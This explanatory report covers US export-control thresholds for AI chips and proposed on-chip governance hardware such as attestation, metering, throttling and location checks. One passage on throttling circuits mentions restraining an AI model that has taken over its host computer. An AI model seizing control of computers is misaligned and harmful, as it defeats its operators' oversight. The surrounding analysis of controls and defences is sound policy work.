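where M is the chip's peak number of MACs per second, in trillions, and b is the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. Since 2 × M is the speed in TFLOP/s, the score is that speed times the number of bits. For the H200 at 16 bits, this gives

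989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The H200 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but each operation counts for half as much, so 1,979 × 8 gives the same score. Many accelerators double their speed when the number of bits halves, so their 8-bit and 16-bit scores often match. When the scores differ, the rules use the highest. Amazon's Trainium3 scores 10,736 at 16 bits and 20,136 at 8, so its TPP is 20,136.

The score counts only dense operations. Using advertised speeds that count skipped zeros as operations would double the H200's score to 31,664, although the chip would perform no more multiplications. The same change would multiply the score of Cerebras's wafer by eight.

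Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres. This area includes all logic dies with non-planar transistors, but not the memory stacks. The H200 has the same 814 mm² die as the H100, so its density is 19.4. A density limit stops designers from avoiding the rules by splitting a fast chip into slower parts. If Nvidia cut the H200 into eight equal pieces, each would have a TPP of only 1,979, but its density would still be 19.4 because its area would also be one-eighth as large.

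### From the A800 to the H20

The table compares the GPUs that Nvidia designed for China with the originals. Link bandwidth is for NVLink and counts both directions.

| GPU | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 400 |
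| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4.8 | 900 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, released its first rule on AI chips on October 7, 2022. The rule applied to chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and at least 600 GB/s of bandwidth to other chips. Nvidia's A100 was slightly above the TPP limit and at the bandwidth limit. Nvidia cut the A100's bandwidth to other chips to 400 GB/s and sold the result as the A800. It then did the same to the H100 to make the H800, which also lost most of its speed at 64-bit arithmetic.

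Because the controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, a chip with slow links was exempt however fast its arithmetic. The H800 was exempt even though it has more than three times the A100's TPP. A design like Cerebras's WSE-3 would also have been exempt, because it exchanges only 150 GB/s with other devices, although its TPP is about 250,000 based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of its dense speed.

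The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap from November 17, 2023. It dropped the link condition and added performance density. A data center chip now needed a license if it met any row of this table:

| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

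Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, narrowly avoids all four. Its dense speed is 148 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. Its density of 2.9 is just under 3.2. The H20 uses the H100's large die with many of the arithmetic units switched off, but the idle silicon still counts as area. A density limit can therefore encourage designers to leave silicon idle, since the H20 would have needed a license if Nvidia had put the same active arithmetic units on a die smaller than 740 mm².

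Nvidia was also free to restore the fast links and improve the memory. The H20 has 900 GB/s of link bandwidth and 96 GB of HBM, 16 GB more than the usual H100. Applying the roofline to a 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights shows what the rule restricted and what it did not:

| Upper limit on speed | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill (tokens per second) | 7,070 | 1,060 |
| Decode for one user (tokens per second) | 48 | 57 |

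The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but can decode faster for a single user. This advantage shrinks with larger batches, because arithmetic starts to limit the H20's speed at only about 18 users.

### Limits on memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, published on December 5, 2024, extended the controls to HBM. It limits memory bandwidth density, a stack's bandwidth divided by its area, to 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Del Sozzo and colleagues had no published data on package areas, but they judge that HBM2 generally seems exportable and that HBM2E and later generations generally are not.

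This limit applies to memory sold separately, which a Chinese company could attach to its own processor, but not to HBM already packaged with a processor. The H20 could therefore still be exported to China with fast HBM, even though the same stacks would have needed a license on their own.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government set this requirement in a letter to one company and left the published thresholds unchanged. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licenses, and in August the government agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue.

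According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy a much faster chip, the H200, with a 25% payment to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026. Until then, the bureau presumed it would deny applications to send such chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

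The rule names two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has the same arithmetic speed as the MI300X, so its TPP is about 20,900, and its memory bandwidth is 6,000 GB/s. The government therefore seems to have chosen the limits to fit existing products. A B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s. Ferreira (2026) reports in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* that by July the government had cleared ZTE, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy H200s but still allowed no Blackwell sales.

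The definition of DRAM bandwidth includes traffic to HBM, graphics memory and any other DRAM the chip can reach, unless the exporter has already counted that traffic as link bandwidth. An independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm the chip's TPP, DRAM bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity, but only TPP and DRAM bandwidth have limits.

### Twelve million TPP per data center

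Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. From November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

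Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12 million, in one data center or across several that share work over a network as a single system. Only the computing available to these companies counts, so a much larger data center can stay below the threshold if it rents them only a small part of its capacity.

The table shows how many GPUs it takes to exceed the threshold and what they provide together. The B300's TPP follows from Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison with the H200.

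| GPU | TPP | GPUs needed | Combined dense 16-bit speed (PFLOP/s) | Combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 750 | 3,640 |
| B300 | About 56,000 | 215 | 484 | 1,720 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 | 344 | 1,650 |

The Rubin row uses Nvidia's dense 4-bit "training" figure of 35 PFLOP/s. The "inference" figure of 50 PFLOP/s, which includes operations the chip skips because they involve zeros, would give a TPP of 200,000 and reduce the number of GPUs needed to reach the threshold to about 60. A single rack of 72 Rubin GPUs totals 10.1 million using the dense figure, which is below the threshold, but would total 14.4 million using the inference figure, which is above it. AMD's Helios rack, with 72 MI455X GPUs, is just below the threshold at 11.6 million.

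At the threshold, the H200s provide more than twice as much 16-bit arithmetic and memory bandwidth as the Rubin GPUs. Rubin gets its high score from 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which doesn't help a customer who trains in 16 bits and helps little with decode for a few users. A Chinese customer doing either kind of work would get more from older chips under the same limit, although the older chips would take up more space and use more electricity. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, the H200s would need about eight months to perform the 6.3 × 10^24 operations used to train Llama 3 70B.

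### Measuring arithmetic alone

The case for a score based only on arithmetic is mostly practical. An exporter can calculate TPP from a specification before shipping, later software updates don't change it, and regulators can add up the scores of many chips. Simplicity was already an issue with the first rule, which one public comment said only a small group of experts could fully understand. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed but simplified the calculation.

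TPP also measures what limits large training runs and prefill. It is much less useful for comparing chips on other work, as estimates of the gap between American and exportable chips show. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300, the fastest GPU in their data, with the best GPU Nvidia could export. The gap was 23.6-fold when the best exportable GPU was the H20, and it fell to 3.54-fold once the government approved the H200. The gap was also 3.54-fold under the 2022 rule, because the H800 has the same TPP as the H200.

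The first two columns of this table compare their estimates with ratios calculated from the chips' ratings. The last column adds Rubin, which came out after the period their data covers.

| Measure | B300 relative to H20 | B300 relative to H200 | Rubin relative to H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 23.6 | 3.54 | 8.8 |
| TPP per dollar | 5.16 | 2.57 | – |
| Dense 16-bit speed | 15.2 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 | 1.7 | 4.0 |

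For single-user decode, where memory bandwidth limits speed, the gap between the B300 and the H20 was therefore about twofold. A government that wants to slow training should focus mostly on the larger number, but that number would mislead a government concerned about the cost of running AI agents.

The same problem affects estimates of how much computing American buyers give up when chips are exported. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the US think tank IFP, calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s for American buyers, because both chips use the same scarce memory stacks. The delayed chips would have 1.7 times the computing power of the exported ones measured by TPP, but only 1.25 times measured by memory bandwidth.

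Others object that software makes any hardware score less meaningful. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that developers can sidestep a TPP limit with methods such as using 16-bit arithmetic and dividing a model's data among many GPUs. Its example is Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Tencent trained on H20s using both methods.

Their example shows that a company can train a strong model on chips with a low TPP. It is weaker evidence against TPP as a measure of chips, because the same software also works on an H100. They put the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance, but its peak arithmetic speed is 15% of the H100's. Tencent would have needed more than six H20s to match the peak speed of each H100.

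### Adding bandwidth

A limit on memory bandwidth would cover chips like the H20, but its effect depends on how the rule combines it with TPP. In 2022, a chip needed a license only if it exceeded the limits on both arithmetic and the speed of links between chips, so adding the second measurement made the rule easier to avoid. If exceeding either limit had been enough, the A800 and H800 would have needed licenses.

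The January 2026 rule gets this partly right. A chip must stay below both limits to receive the more lenient review, so a designer can't make up for excess bandwidth by reducing arithmetic. But the bandwidth limit applies only to chips that already need a license because of their TPP and density. By the published numbers, a successor to the H20 with the same arithmetic and Rubin's 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth would need no license. It could decode a 70-billion-parameter model for one user at up to 274 tokens per second. To restrict it, the government would have to rely on letters like the one it sent Nvidia in 2025.

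The November 2026 rule has no bandwidth limit. It also covers only chips in the controlled categories, so H20s apparently would not count toward the 12 million. Yet a thousand H20s have 4,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than the 758 H200s in the table above.

DRAM bandwidth also excludes on-chip SRAM, which a Groq LPU reads at 150 TB/s, over 30 times the H200's memory bandwidth. But counting SRAM bandwidth in the same way would overrate many chips, because almost every processor has a very high combined SRAM bandwidth. The H100's processing blocks read their SRAM at a combined 33 TB/s, but that doesn't help much when the weights are in HBM. A fair measure would have to consider the fast memory's capacity as well as its speed.

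### Limiting the architecture

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) estimated how fast many possible chips that comply with the rules would run a language model. The best designs were 27% faster than a baseline restricted chip at decode but only 4% faster at prefill. The rules cap arithmetic, so, as the roofline would suggest, designers can do little to speed up prefill but can still speed up decode by improving the memory system.

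Ning and Wentzlaff also tested how well different measurements predict performance. Chips with the same peak arithmetic speed can differ widely on a real workload. When they combined peak speed with limits on architectural features, the spread of results was up to 42.4 times narrower. This figure is the best case and comes from modelled chips, but it is strong evidence that peak speed alone leaves out most of what a regulator needs to know about inference.

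Ning and Wentzlaff therefore propose that governments start from a chip's architecture, which could help separate gaming GPUs from AI chips. The current rules are more lenient toward chips not designed or marketed for data centers, so a chip's treatment can depend on how its maker advertises it. They suggest architectural limits that would leave a GPU useful for games but inherently slow at AI. As a rough illustration, without its tensor cores the V100 would have kept its full speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but only a quarter of its 16-bit speed.

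*Defying Moore*, a study of chips on the older 12-nanometre process, finds that how a chip uses its arithmetic capacity can matter as much as how much it has. It models a specialized design called Galileo, which removes the GPU's large registers and sends data directly to the cores that need it. One version has almost the same peak speed as Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100, but the model predicts that it would be 2.5 times as fast at inference and 2.2 times as fast at training across a set of MLPerf workloads. A larger version would be 1.4 times as fast as a 5-nanometre H100 at inference and 1.1 times as fast at training, although it would be slower at training BERT.

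The study also estimates how much a newer process helps. It divides a program's running time into shares limited by memory bandwidth, arithmetic and delay, and calculates

speedup = 1 / (r_bw / s_bw + r_c / s_c + r_l / s_l)

where each r is a share of the time and each s is how much faster that part becomes. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometres could make arithmetic 14.5 times as fast, but it does nothing for the HBM, so s_bw is 1. If memory limits 35% of the time, arithmetic 64% and delay 1%, the program runs only about 2.5 times as fast. The highest estimate for typical language models is 2.9 times.

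These results don't show that a 12-nanometre chip could replace a current GPU. Nobody built Galileo, so the comparison uses its simulated speed and published results for Nvidia's chips. The workloads were also small by today's standards, and the two versions have only 16 and 32 GB of memory. Both versions depend on HBM, which Chinese companies have found harder to buy since December 2024.

MLPerf training results support the more general point that equal TPP doesn't mean equal speed. Google's TPU v4 was 1.15 to 1.67 times as fast as the A100, although its TPP of 4,400 is 12% lower.

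Architectural limits can quickly become outdated. A limit on the size of a GPU's matrix units or caches would be hard to apply to a systolic array or a wafer, and a rule written for today's models might not cover the features that matter for the next ones. TPP applies to all these designs in the same way. Architectural limits therefore seem most useful for narrow questions, such as which gaming GPUs to exempt, and less suitable as the main test.

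### Testing real workloads

A regulator could avoid many of these problems by measuring how quickly a chip trains or runs a standard model. This test would reflect arithmetic, memory and links in the proportions that a real job needs. Del Sozzo and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison relies on theoretical peaks. Nvidia calculates its peaks from a boosted clock speed that a chip can sustain only briefly before it exceeds its rated power.

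Benchmark results are difficult to use for export controls because they depend on software. Nvidia's GB300 became 2.77 times as fast on one MLPerf test in six months with no change to the hardware. A chip could pass an export test with immature software and exceed the limit after the buyer updates the software. Manufacturers would also have a reason to submit slow software, whereas they usually try to maximize benchmark scores.

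Software restrictions on chips can be easy to remove. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, can exchange data directly with other GPUs, but Nvidia's driver blocked this. Gupta and colleagues report that in June 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp released a modified driver that removed the block. A test with the official driver would not have detected the chip's ability to exchange data this way.

Simple tests would be harder to manipulate than tests on full models. A laboratory could time a large matrix multiplication and a long read from memory, using the fastest software available for each, and compare the results with the exporter's figures. The Bureau of Industry and Security already requires laboratories to confirm similar specifications for chips like the H200. Tests on full models would be more useful for setting the limits, because they could show how much arithmetic and bandwidth each kind of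 work needs. Officials would have to repeat these tests as models change, since a limit that suits dense models and short prompts may be wrong for agents with long contexts.

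## What governance features a chip design can carry

Export thresholds apply when a company ships a chip, but circuits on the chip could help monitor or restrict its use after the sale. They could prove which software is running, count operations or slow the chip if its license lapses. Leading AI chips already contain some of the necessary parts, because cloud customers want to protect their data from the companies that run the data centers. Most of the parts that would limit how owners use a chip have been proposed but not built.

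### Security hardware already on the chip

A root of trust is a small block of circuits that all the chip's other security checks depend on. It runs first when the chip starts, and it relies on a private key that no other chip has. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia fuses such a key into each H100 during manufacture. The GPU also checks for a valid signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware.

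A digital signature is a number computed from a file and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing a single bit of the file makes the check fail. An owner therefore can't replace Nvidia's firmware with a modified version unless the check has a flaw.

The H100 also has performance counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, power and link traffic. Engineers use these counters to find bottlenecks. Firmware can access them, and Nvidia did not design them to resist tampering by the GPU's owner.

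### Attestation step by step

Attestation lets a chip prove its identity and its firmware version to a distant computer, called the verifier.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip a private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. Each time the chip starts, the root of trust computes a hash of the firmware and security settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.
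3. The verifier sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the hashes, and returns the result with its certificate.
5. The verifier checks both signatures and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. The random number rules out a recording of an old report.
6. If everything matches, the customer releases the key that decrypts its model and data.

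This proves that the customer is using a genuine H100 running known firmware. A regulator would want to know more, such as how many operations a training run used. The hashes would then also have to cover the training program, and someone would have to inspect that program to know what it does. Ansari cites an assessment that such detailed checks are not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data.

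Attestation needs only a key and a small control processor, so it suits every kind of accelerator. The number of attestation reports ranges from one for a system built around a single wafer to 9,216 for a full pod of Ironwood TPUs.

### Confidential computing and the TPU 8tx

Companies normally encrypt data in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt it to compute with it (Dotson, 2026, *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*). Confidential computing hides the decrypted data from everyone else with access to the machine, including the cloud company's administrators. With an H100, the customer's program runs in a protected part of the host CPU. The GPU blocks outside access to its memory, and the two processors encrypt what they send each other. The H100 does not encrypt its HBM, which Nvidia considers hard to tap because it is inside the package.

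The tensor cores run at normal speed in this mode, so most of the slowdown comes from encrypted transfers between the CPU and GPU. Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing, tested language models on an H100 in 2024 with the protection on and off. Throughput fell by less than 7% on typical queries and hardly at all on the largest model. Decode suits this mode because the host sends the GPU little more than tokens.

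Training on many GPUs is harder to protect because the GPUs constantly exchange data. Ansari reports that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs that run on several GPUs at once. Nvidia says Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic, and it advertises protection for a whole 72-GPU Rubin rack, so this limit seems to be easing. The largest training runs would still need to protect traffic between racks.

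Google announced its TPU 8tx for confidential inference in November 2026. Dotson describes a secure hardware enclave that isolates customers' data and model weights. Slashdot's *Google Unveils Two New Specialized AI Chips* (2026) reports that the system encrypts data at the chip level and will arrive in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware, it uses AMD EPYC host processors instead of Google's own Arm chips. AMD's server processors can isolate a whole virtual machine, so the new hosts probably provide part of the protection. The 8tx uses the same accelerator as the 8t, so Google apparently did not need a new die for this feature. Google has not published overhead figures.

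### How ready the proposed additions are

In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 governance mechanisms. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a production system or functional prototype. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

| Feature | Main hardware involved | Ansari's rating |
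|---|---|---|
| Attestation based on commercial security features | Root of trust and device key | Near-term |
| Attestation secure against a government with physical access | The same parts with much stronger protection | Requires R&D |
| Metering of computation | Counters or a separate processor | Requires R&D |
| Licenses that expire | Signature checker and a circuit that slows the chip | Requires R&D |
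| Limits on links | Link controllers | Speculative on the chip, near-term in outside network equipment |
| Location checks by signal delay | Device key and network connection | Near-term in software, requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |

Most of the mechanisms rated as deployable, such as billing records, power monitoring and inspections, operate outside the chip. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, so they could miss unpublished progress at chip companies.

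### Metering computation

The cheapest meter would reuse the chip's existing performance counters, but it would also be the easiest for an owner to defeat. A design by Petrie spreads about 10,000 small security blocks over the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%, which is consistent with Ansari's figure of under 1% of the die area.

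The FlexHEG design instead uses a separate "guarantee processor". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as a small supervisor that is sealed in a tamper-proof box with the AI chip and monitors every instruction and data transfer. The box is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but nobody has published how much the processor would slow the chip. It would have to monitor six times as much link traffic on an H200 as on Cerebras's WSE-3. Ansari found that nobody had fabricated either design or tested it against physical attack.

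The meter would also differ between chips. A GPU could count matrix instructions in each of its SMs. A TPU has a few large arrays, so a meter could multiply each array's active cycles by its number of cells. This method would count padding zeros as work. Cerebras would have to repeat any added block in every die of its wafer or do the metering outside the wafer.

A regulator cannot identify a large training run from a single chip's meter. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 10^21 operations in a month, whether it is training one model or serving many users. A run of 10^25 operations would occupy 10,000 such chips for a month, so a regulator would need signed totals from all of them and a way to tell which chips worked on the same model.

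### Licenses that expire

A chip license is a signed message that sets a budget of operations, an expiry date or both. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a version in which the chip or its firmware checks the license offline, and a limit fixed in hardware caps what any license can allow. The owner has to go online only to renew the license.

In Petrie's design, each security block checks the license's signature with a public key in permanent memory. It also generates a random number that the license must include, so an owner can't use the same license twice. A license that expires on a set date requires a clock that the owner can't turn back, and one that allows a set number of operations requires a reliable meter.

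When the license runs out, the chip could stop or slow down. One proposal would cut it to 1% of its computing performance. Intel already does something similar by selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But an H200 with 1% of its 16-bit arithmetic speed would still have 9.9 TFLOP/s, slightly more than it needs to decode a 70-billion-parameter model for one user at 69 tokens per second. To prevent this, the chip would also have to restrict access to memory.

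Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, designed circuits that could do this. They simulated an A100 and restricted different parts of its memory system, including the L2 cache that all its SMs share:

| Change | Effect on prefill | Effect on decode |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache cut to an eighth of its size | Up to 80% slower | Negligible |
| L2 delay increased eightfold | Negligible | 80% slower |

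An operator could therefore slow one phase and leave the other almost untouched. The circuits need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, which store one bit each, and performance settles within 80,000 clock cycles, or about 0.06 milliseconds. Software can't reach the controls, because the design is meant to restrain both a human attacker and an AI model that has taken over the host computer. The design is more specific than most earlier enforcement proposals, but it exists only in simulation.

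These controls suit GPUs best. A TPU has no such cache, so Google would have to slow the chip's copy engines or clock. Each Cerebras core reads its own SRAM, so slowing the clock would again be the simplest choice. On Groq's LPU, an unplanned memory delay would disrupt the compiler's schedule and could cause wrong results.

### Limits on links

Large training runs need fast links between chips, so a chip could offer full bandwidth only to an approved group of neighbouring chips. One proposal Ansari describes would limit traffic outside the group to less than 1 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s over an H200's NVLink. Each chip would use its device key to identify the others, and its link controllers would enforce the limit.

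On a GPU, a link limit would have to cover the connection to the host as well as NVLink, because data can also leave the server through the host. A TPU forwards messages for other TPUs, so approving only its direct neighbors would not limit how many TPUs are connected. Google's optical switches could limit that number without any change to the chip, but the data center's operator controls them. Link limits are weakest on a wafer-scale chip, because one WSE-3 can do as much dense 16-bit arithmetic as about 16 H100s without sending data off the wafer.

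Newer training methods also exchange data much less often. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but the results suggest that link limits will become less useful.

### Location checks by signal delay

For a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's greatest possible distance is

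d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time for the round trip. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 km away, which rules out mainland China. Extra delay can only make a chip seem farther away, so a slow reply proves nothing.

This method needs no new circuits on a chip that can already sign messages, and it works equally well for GPUs, TPUs and wafers. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

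Location checks are also the feature closest to being used. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates a GPU's location partly from the delay in its messages to Nvidia's servers. Customers can choose whether to install it, and Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled chips within six months of becoming law.

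### Security, trust and replacement

A circuit that can disable a chip gives attackers a new target, and anyone who stole the signing key could threaten whole data centers. Supporters reply that several governments could share control of the key and that manufacturers could use open designs that outsiders can inspect. Ansari rates shared control as speculative, so this answer is weak for now. Features that only report information are safer, because a thief couldn't use a stolen key to shut anything down.

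Buyers may also avoid chips that another government could control. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. Nvidia denied the allegation and argued publicly against building kill switches into chips. Confidential computing avoids this problem because buyers want it for their own protection. Buyers should also have little objection to optional location software, but smugglers have no reason to install it.

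An owner with physical access can attack the hardware directly, and makers of confidential computing systems generally don't promise to stop sophisticated physical attacks. The risk is growing for TPUs because, according to Vahdat, customers can now put them in their own data centers. LeMagIT's *Puces IA : Google élargit sa gamme de TPU, pour les entreprises* (2026) considers the 8tx better suited to private data centers than to the cloud.

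Ansari replies that protection doesn't have to be perfect. To deter companies, it only has to make tampering cost more than compliance. A government's laboratory could alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be impractical, and inspectors could look for the damage. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacture is more dangerous because it would affect every chip in a production run. Better protection takes up space on the chip, and Ansari considers 40,000 transistors per block a tight budget. Doubling it would still use only about 1% of the H100's transistors.

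Ansari cites an estimate that new hardware features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely, so a project that began now would take effect between 2032 and 2034. Features that need only new firmware could reach installed chips much sooner. New chip generations also quickly make up a large share of total computing power, since one Rubin GPU does as much 16-bit arithmetic as four H200s. But owners could keep using older chips without the new controls.
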